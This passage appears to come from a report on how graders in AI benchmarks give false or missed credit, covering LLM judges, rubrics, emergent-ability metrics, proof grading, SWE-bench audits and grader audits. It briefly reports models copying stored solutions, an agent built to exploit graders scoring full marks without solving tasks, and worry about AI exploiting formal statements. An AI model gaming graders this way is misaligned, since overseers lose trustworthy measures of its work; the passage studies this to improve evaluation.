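Some missed credit comes from judges that don't accept the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the keys of simple factual questions with wrong answers and told 13 judges to grade by the new keys. Half of the answers matched the new key and half matched the old one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The judges made their worst errors on answers that matched the new key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

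When the key is wrong, as in the GSM8K problem about Adrien's salary, a judge that overrides it can give credit for the right answer. But the evaluator would then be measuring agreement with the judge's knowledge while reporting agreement with the key. It would be better for the judge to apply the key and flag the conflict for a person to check.

Graders can mark down valid but unusual answers even when the key is right. *Puzzling-Bench* reports an estimate, by an author who knows the website, that about 5 percent of its puzzles have more than one valid answer. The grader credits only the one that the puzzle's writer accepted. *QEDBENCH* describes a worse case, in which a problem rests on a false premise. Judges rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and marked down solvers who corrected the premise.

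A judge may also be weaker than the model it grades. In *Puzzling-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8 percent of the puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.8, the main judge, solved 62.9 percent. Opus 4.8 and another judge agreed on 90.9 percent of their verdicts on GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, compared with 95.3 percent across all models. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to GPT-6.1 Sol's longer replies. Its score still varied by only 1.2 points between judges. This is fairly good evidence that a judge with a complete answer key can grade a stronger model's short answers, though it can't rule out errors that all the judges share.

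Weak judges do much worse, even with an answer key. On the same puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

### Adding up a rubric

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *vᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a common formula is

score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / (sum of the positive weights)

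Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain. A rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the possible causes and 5 for plain language, and takes away 10 for advising them to wait until morning. A clear explanation that never mentions an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, the same as a curt instruction to call one, though only the second would get the person to hospital. Giving 0 to any answer that doesn't tell them to call an ambulance would fix this.

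An all-or-nothing rule passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. This suits tasks where any fault makes the result useless, but it magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a ten-item rubric gets 95 percent of the points on average, but its chance of passing under the all-or-nothing rule is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

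### The dispute over sudden abilities

The same multiplication underlies a long argument about how AI progresses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion.

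In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the metric. As with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up: a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets a whole answer of *L* digits right with probability *pᴸ*, if the errors are independent. For five digits:

| Accuracy per digit | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right |
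|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.95 |

Between the last two rows, the average number of correct digits per answer rises by less than 0.5, but the model's score rises from 59 to 95 percent. If the answers in the addition results have three digits, the formula converts scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent into per-digit accuracies of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, a much steadier rise for models that differ so much in size.

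Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on stored outputs from the GPT-3 family. They replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, and the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also enlarged the test, because a small one can make a weak ability look absent. A model that is right once in 500 tries will usually score 0 on 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities. One requires an exact match with the answer key, and the other gives 1 or 0 for a multiple-choice answer.

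Critics replied that a smooth metric can mislead too. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 to 4237 + 5487 needs only one digit corrected to give 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that is always certain of A averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears better, although neither can tell a right option from a wrong one. The same study found abrupt improvements under continuous metrics once a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

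Later work suggests that chance in training can also make a capability seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. At many sizes, some models learned the task and others didn't. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. According to Berti and colleagues, the models still fell into two distinct groups when scored with a continuous metric.

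Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards that found no sharp jumps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because different kinds of model may jump at different sizes, and pooling them would smooth the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that all-or-nothing grading can create a jump in scores, but wrong if they meant that it creates every jump. An evaluator can report both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores from the same outputs. The all-or-nothing score is more relevant for a bank transfer, where getting four out of five digits right is no use. The partial-credit score is more useful for a dangerous ability, because it can rise well before the first complete success.

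### Grading proofs

Competition mathematics has both kinds of grading. Some contests ask for a number, which a program can compare with a key, though this also rewards a right number from bad reasoning. Olympiad problems ask for a proof and often state the conclusion in the question, so there is nothing to extract. The grader has to check every step and decide how much an incomplete argument is worth, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. (Proofs in a formal language, which a program can check, avoid the need for a judge.)

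*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared human grades of models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with grades from three language-model judges, each given a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example. Two of the judges, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, inflated scores by a factor of up to 22, which is possible only if the human score was below 5 percent of the maximum. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human grades but graded solutions from OpenAI models differently from the rest.

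Both solvers and judges soon improved. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) note that leading systems reportedly solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They had a judge study reference solutions and write a rubric for each problem, which brought its partial credit closer to human grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a judge with experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The correlation between the judge's and the experts' average grades for each model was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. It fell to 0.87 on the advanced problems across 170 internal models.

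High correlations like these can hide errors. A judge that gave every model two points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts, and errors on individual proofs can cancel out when scores are averaged. The paper recommends using its judge alongside human checking.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured agreement on the grades themselves, using a form of kappa that weights each error by the square of its size. Confusing a 7 with a 0 therefore counts 49 times as much as confusing it with a 6. Their method improved on the best earlier judge by 26.4 percent on this measure, and its grading error was 14 percent smaller. This is real progress, but most of the error remains. They write that checking proofs still relies mainly on experts.

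### Agreement with experts in medicine

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is one of the largest rubric evaluations, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Each criterion has a weight that the judge doesn't see, and some subtract points. Pombal and colleagues found that judges' preference for their own answers shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that subtract points were especially vulnerable to this bias, as were those about communication and emergency referrals. Since no program can check such criteria, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as their standard.

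However, a majority of judges may not agree with experts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the best single judge matched the human labels on 78.5 percent of HealthBench verdicts, and a combination of judges matched them on 80.0 percent. Letting the judges reason for longer didn't help. On seven other sets of answers, rated on a scale, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

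Noise in the human labels could explain part of that pattern, because two careful judges will agree with each other more than with a careless person. The judges may also share mistakes, in which case adding more of them to a panel would make the verdicts more consistent but no more accurate. Comparing experts with one another, as *MA-Bench* did with its planners, would help distinguish these explanations.

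How evaluators report agreement also matters. Norman and colleagues found that judges matching about 85 percent of human preferences had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. That correction doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85 percent agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out every pair that people had called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest. An evaluator should therefore report how often the judge wrongly gave credit and how often it wrongly withheld it, on a sample that includes the doubtful cases. One also needs those two rates to correct a score for the judge's errors.

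## Grading with software tests, proof checkers and repeated attempts

For code and formal proofs, an evaluator can replace the judge with a program that runs the code or checks every step of the proof. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the submitted code and check whether it does what it should. The suite still depends on decoding conventions, because it reduces a long and varied output, perhaps changes to several files, to "solved" or "not solved".

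Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the only test checks that [3, 1] becomes [1, 3]. A function that reverses its input passes, which is false credit. If the test calls the function `sort_numbers`, a name that isn't in the task, a correct function with another name fails, which is missed credit. Adding tests reduces false credit but can't eliminate it, because a suite can only try some of the possible inputs, and no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same results. Each added test may also contain a requirement that isn't in the task.

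### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue (a bug report or a request) and the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it. The grader applies the model's patch (its changes to the code), then runs tests that failed before the developers' own fix, along with tests that already passed. The model never sees the tests, and it gets the point only if all of them pass.

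Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems. OpenAI kept 500 and presented them in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a more reliable benchmark. AI companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

Eighteen months later OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). Of the 138 problems, 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow, requiring details of the developers' own solution, and 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour that the task didn't mention.

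One task with narrow tests asks for diagrams that take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task doesn't name, so a working solution without that function fails before the tests check its behavior. A task with wide tests comes from a change that fixed three separate problems in one mathematical function. The task description covers only one of these problems, but the tests cover all three.

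The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had once estimated. The true share may be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 problems. The audit also concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept incorrect code. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis that looked for incorrect code that passed the tests. It found that agents had passed 5.2 percent of the Verified tasks with incorrect patches, and that 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

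Narrow tests do more harm when a model has seen the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have introduced it. A better programmer who had never read about that version would probably fail them. On tasks like this, the score depends on how well a model remembers the project. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of tasks.

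OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI stopped recommending it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

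If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of those passes. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable as written. This roughly fits OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

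### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A patch can pass sound tests and still be one that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, wouldn't want. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that their projects had accepted years before. They didn't know who had written each patch.

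The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

METR's calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 68 percent, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The two gaps imply average scores of about 58 percent from the tests and 23 percent from the maintainers, so a gap of about 16 points would remain even if the true rate for human patches were 55 percent.

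How much of the gap is false credit depends on the claim being made. Some patches fixed the bug but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and rejecting them doesn't weaken a claim that the model can fix bugs. Maintainers found that other patches hadn't solved the problem or had broken something else, so passing the tests had earned those patches false credit. METR adds that the models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after comments, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much larger tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers, so its results aren't directly comparable.

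The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on just 1 of the 27 issues where METR looked for one, fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest. Much of the difference is due to sampling, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common.

By late 2026, Epoch AI had labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the results of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to quote scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect.

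Some newer benchmarks test their graders before they test any models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) requires the reference solution to each of its 100 tasks to score 1, and both the untouched project and a change with no effect to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. The alternative patches help catch tests that are too narrow, and the lazy ones help catch tests that are too weak. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3 percent, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra, which scores 63.7 percent, isn't statistically significant.

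In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an AI agent writes tests adapted to each submitted solution. This should keep correct code from failing because it uses unexpected names, but the agent could also fit the tests to the code's mistakes, a risk that fixed tests reduce.

A benchmark's score also depends on how it combines test results. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of 101 assignments in a simulated software company. The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8 percent of their assignments.

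### Agents that did nothing

Graders for agents often check the state an agent leaves behind, such as the contents of a database. In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline or shop. Some customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, which also happens if the agent does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent succeeded on 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o. In a talk, *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), one of the researchers, adds that doing nothing also beat o3-mini.

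The Agentic Benchmark Checklist draws on this and similar cases and has two main requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and the grader should report success if and only if the agent solved the task (outcome validity). Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The flaws raised some scores and lowered others. One benchmark overstated models' success rate at writing correct code for graphics processors by about 31 points. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low.

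These problems continued after the checklist. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent designed to exploit graders scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks without solving any task. Ordinary models may rarely try to exploit graders, but even without trying, they can earn the points that τ-bench gives an agent that does nothing.

The software around a model, called the scaffold, can also account for most of the model's score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the records,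 which left the models almost nothing to decide.

The scorer also failed to compare the submitted records with the true ones. It checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own report. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

Fixing only one of the faults did not produce an accurate comparison. When the researchers replaced only the scorer, the models still tied because the scaffold was making the same good decisions for all of them. When they gave the decisions to the models but kept the old scorer, it measured the resulting differences incorrectly. With both changes, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for two older open models. The zeros may not reflect poor decisions, since the new arrangement also requires a model to write out the whole set of records, and a weak model may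 decide sensibly but fail at the copying.

A score of zero can be just as misleading. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly, all from the development of a command-line benchmark. They checked whether the task author's reference solution passed, whether technical faults had caused most of the failures, and whether an agent could get past the grader without doing the task. Only 78 tasks passed these checks. Of the rest, 14 had a reference solution that failed, 8 had failures caused mostly by technical faults, 4 could be passed only by exploiting the grader, and 21 had too little evidence to judge. For 53 of the 78, the reference solution had been run only once, so even those tasks aren't certain to be sound.

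*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
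| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In all, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3 percent) were wrong. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields, had no detected errors, while WebArena's matching of written answers rejected correct ones. The problems in AssistantBench came from websites that had stopped working or blocked the agent. Most benchmarks had only about two dozen runs, so their individual error rates are rough. Because the audit covered only failures, it can't be used to estimate how many recorded successes were false.

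### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof can establish that a sorting function sorts every list, whereas a test suite tries only a few. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks such proofs. An evaluator gives the system a theorem stated in Lean, and the system supplies a proof. Lean's core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The evaluator must also reject proofs that add their own axioms or leave a marked gap, because Lean permits both. Barring a rare bug in the checker, a proof that passes these checks proves the theorem as stated, so nobody has to read it to confirm that it is correct.

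People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, because small conventions can change its meaning. For instance, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may have a different meaning in Lean.

In November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's online forum, that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had by itself proved problem 124, one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Aristotle had solved a weaker version of the problem.

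The problem concerns a set of whole numbers *d*, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1 (here, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, using each power of each number at most once. The weaker version also allows the power *d*⁰, which is 1, and this makes the proof short.

Take the powers in order of size. Suppose that those taken so far add up to *S* and can make every number from 0 to *S*, and let *N* be the next power. The powers of each *d* taken so far add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding over all the bases gives

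*S* ≥ (*N* − 1) × Σ 1/(*d* − 1) ≥ *N* − 1

So *N* is at most *S* + 1, and including it extends the range to *S* + *N* without a gap. Repeating this step reaches every whole number.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper, excludes 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. The argument above then fails because 3, 4, 7, 9 and so on can't make 5 or 6. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop. Erdős posed the easier version in later papers, apparently without noticing how easy it was. A formal statement can therefore match a published question without matching the intended one. A very short proof of a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to reread the statement.

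People have taken precautions with the formal statements of other problems. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise the proof for Erdős problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand, to guard against exploits by the AI. For problem 728, people discussing the question had agreed on a formal version closer to what Erdős intended than an older one. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, then translated the Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle into ordinary mathematics, which lets a mathematician who doesn't know Lean compare the result with the original question.

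Benchmarks need the same care. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, selected them. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, so one accidentally easy problem statement could account for half of such a score.

### Choosing among many attempts

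Evaluators often give a system several attempts at each task. The score called pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Some mathematics competitions have answers from 000 to 999, so a random guess is right with probability 0.001. In 1,000 attempts, random guessing succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

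| Attempts | At least one random guess is right (%) | Same, with no guess repeated (%) | Most common random guess is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 |

A list of all 1,000 possible answers contains no information about the question. Picking the right one takes about ten bits, which the grader supplies by comparing every attempt with the answer key.

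The last column shows majority voting, in which the most common answer becomes the system's single answer. This needs no answer key, but it still needs an extractor and normalisation. Random guessing gains nothing from it, because each of the 1,000 answers is equally likely to be the most common.

Voting can also hide an ability. Suppose a model attempts the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk 100 times. It gives the correct answer, 616, in 30 attempts, and 700 in 40 because it fails to subtract the 24 gallons she kept. Voting returns 700, while pass@100 counts the problem as solved. Both results are partly right, because the model can produce the correct answer but can't identify it among its attempts.

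Whether pass@*k* is fair therefore depends on whether the user will have a way to pick out a correct attempt. Someone who wants a Lean proof can run Lean on a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes, so the score describes what they would get. A programmer with a good test suite is in a similar position. But SWE-bench's hidden tests include some that the developers wrote along with their fix, and a user with a new bug wouldn't have those, just as a user with a mathematics problem wouldn't have the answer key.

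In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers, gives models new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. When they gave credit only if a judge also accepted the reasoning, the trained models kept their lead on competition mathematics.

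The objection is reasonable for three-digit answers, since 256 blind guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. It is weaker for programming tasks, where Yue's group saw a similar pattern and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass. The judge used in the reply also makes errors.

Work on agents in 2026 has given more attention to the opposite measure, how often a system succeeds on every attempt at a task. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of attempts has a 99.97 percent chance of at least one success in five, but only a 33 percent chance of five successes. Zhang and colleagues ran their repaired benchmark under many random conditions. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but scored 0.00 in its worst case, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787. Stronger models have the same weakness on harder tasks. Pigott ran seven of them five times on each of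 100 tasks, and on 80 of those tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

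## Measuring how much of a score is due to the grader

An evaluator can audit a grader in five steps: grade stored outputs under several rules, replace the outputs with uninformative text, bound the effect of parse failures, estimate the grader's error rates, and compare those rates between systems. A computer does nearly all the work in the early steps, but the later ones need people to read outputs.

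Suppose two systems, X and Y, answer the same 1,000 short-answer questions. The extractor takes the text after `ANSWER:`, and a judge decides whether it matches the answer key. X scores 70.4 percent and Y scores 73.0 percent. The evaluator wants to know whether Y is really better.

### Grade the stored outputs again

The evaluator first saves the systems' outputs and grades the same ones each time, so any change in a score must come from the grader. Running the systems again could change the outputs as well. Verma found that replacing one component of the software that runs a model changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, even with the same model and prompts. Even when no component is replaced, a provider may process requests in different batches, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns can change outputs at the setting meant to remove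 randomness.

Next, the evaluator lists and runs every admissible grader. Here, the two extractors and two judges, P and Q, combine to make four graders.

| Extractor | Judge | System X (%) | System Y (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `ANSWER:` | P | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| After `ANSWER:` | Q | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Last line | P | 76.0 | 74.1 |
| Last line | Q | 75.1 | 73.4 |

X's score varies by 6.2 points and Y's by 2.0. Switching judges never changes which system scores higher, but switching extractors does, so the evaluator should read the outputs on which the extractors disagree.

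For these 1,000 outputs, the difference between two graders is exact. It becomes an estimate only when the evaluator wants to know how the graders would differ on similar questions. Suppose that with judge P, reading the last line gains X a point on 60 questions and loses it one on 4, for a net rise of 5.6 points. The standard error is

√(60 + 4 − 56²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 4.1 to 7.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the interval more than twice as wide.

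A judge should also grade the same outputs twice under identical conditions. If 30 of its 1,000 verdicts flip in random directions, the score will typically move by about five verdicts (√30), or half a point. The 0.6-point difference between the two judges' scores for X could then be noise.

The spread depends on which graders the evaluator includes. Verma's three extractors differed by 35.8 points on the same outputs, but by 2.5 points without the one that often picked a number from the middle of the working. Both figures are correct, so a spread means little without a list of the graders used. The evaluator should choose the graders, like the rules, before seeing any scores.

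### Replace the outputs with uninformative text

The removal test shows how many points the grader gives when the system has contributed nothing. No single replacement tests everything. These are possible results for the main grader, which reads what follows `ANSWER:` and uses judge P:

| Replacement for each output | Points out of 1,000 | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 | Rules for missing answers |
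| `ANSWER:` and a full stop | 6 | A judge that accepts an empty answer |
| X's output for a different question | 21 | Credit for format, style and a plausible kind of answer |
| `ANSWER: It depends on the circumstances` | 11 | Credit for vagueness |

Empty outputs can expose a grader that picks a default option, or one that checks a database the agent should leave unchanged. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench was such a test. But in the example, the extractor finds no marker in an empty output, so the output never reaches the judge. The second row passes the extractor and tests the judge.

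Shuffled outputs keep the system's usual length, formatting and mix of answers, but break the connection with the question. The evaluator should shuffle only among questions of the same type, since any judge can reject a date when the key is a sum of money. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling also gives a better baseline than assuming one in four. If a model answers A, B, C and D on 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of questions, and the keys are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, shuffled outputs will match

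0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.27

of the time, so 27 percent requires no knowledge of the subject.

A generic output is one fixed text that the evaluator submits as the answer to every question. It can be a hedge, a list of all the options, or a single label. On R-Judge, for example, answering "unsafe" every time outscored several models. Trying several generic outputs is worthwhile because a judge that rejects one vague sentence may accept another.

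When the baseline is high, the raw score needs adjusting. A system with a score *S* and a baseline *r* has covered (*S* − *r*) / (1 − *r*) of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. On yes-or-no questions where shuffled outputs score 50 percent, a system that scores 70 percent has covered only 40 percent of that distance.

If none of 300 uninformative outputs earns a point, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the grader accepts fewer than 1 percent of such outputs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But this bound does not apply to ordinary wrong answers, which a judge may be more likely to accept. For example, $661 is much closer to the correct answer of $616 than an answer taken from another question would be. The removal test therefore tends to understate false credit.

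A test with empty outputs can also miss a grader that finishes the system's work, because an empty output leaves nothing to finish. To test for this, the evaluator can delete the last step from correct outputs. In the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, the output might stop after establishing that she sold 176 gallons at $3.50 each. A judge that still gives the point has done the multiplication or filled in the answer from the key. If a judge accepts 30 of 200 such outputs, or 15 percent, and 4 percent of the system's real outputs stop at a similar place, the judge's leniency would add about 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 percentage points to the score.

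### Bound the effect of parse failures

X leaves out the marker in 120 of its 1,000 outputs, so the extractor can't read them. The grader accepts 80 percent of the rest. X's score depends on how the evaluator handles those 120 outputs.

| Treatment of unread outputs | Calculation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.88 × 0.80 | 70.4 |
| Exclude | 0.80 | 80.0 |
| Count as right | 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 | 82.4 |

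If the grader's verdicts on the outputs it could parse are correct, X's true accuracy is between 70.4 and 82.4 percent. The width of this range always equals the share of outputs that failed to parse. Excluding those outputs gives a figure inside the range, but it assumes that the model was right as often on them as on the rest.

These bounds can show that a gain in score is too uncertain to establish a real improvement. When Adeyemi and colleagues tested telegraphic answers, Gemma-4-E4B's score rose 35.3 points while its share of readable outputs rose from 49 to 88 percent. Suppose the grader marked the answers it couldn't read as wrong and made no other mistakes. The true accuracy could then have been up to 51 points above the first score and up to 12 points above the second, so the real change could have been anywhere from a loss of 15.7 points to a gain of 47.3. Their threshold of 95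 percent readable outputs limits the uncertainty in the first score to 5 points.

Reading a sample of the failures narrows the range quickly. If a person reads 40 of X's 120 unread outputs and finds 22 right answers, the estimated score is 70.4 + 12 × 0.55 = 77.0 percent, give or take about two points. This is worth the hour or two it takes, since the extractor has already flagged which outputs to read.

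An overall parse rate can hide differences between systems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tests 53 models with an extractor that tries four kinds of rule in turn and finds an answer in 98.7 percent of outputs. The other 1.3 percent can hardly matter on average, but it could matter when two models have similar scores. Qwen3-14B beat the larger Qwen3-32B by only 2.4 points and scored 6.2 points higher for following instructions, so an evaluator would want each model's parse rate before concluding that the smaller one is better at arithmetic. The paper reports instruction-following next to accuracy for every model, which makes such cases easy to spot.

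### Estimate the grader's error rates

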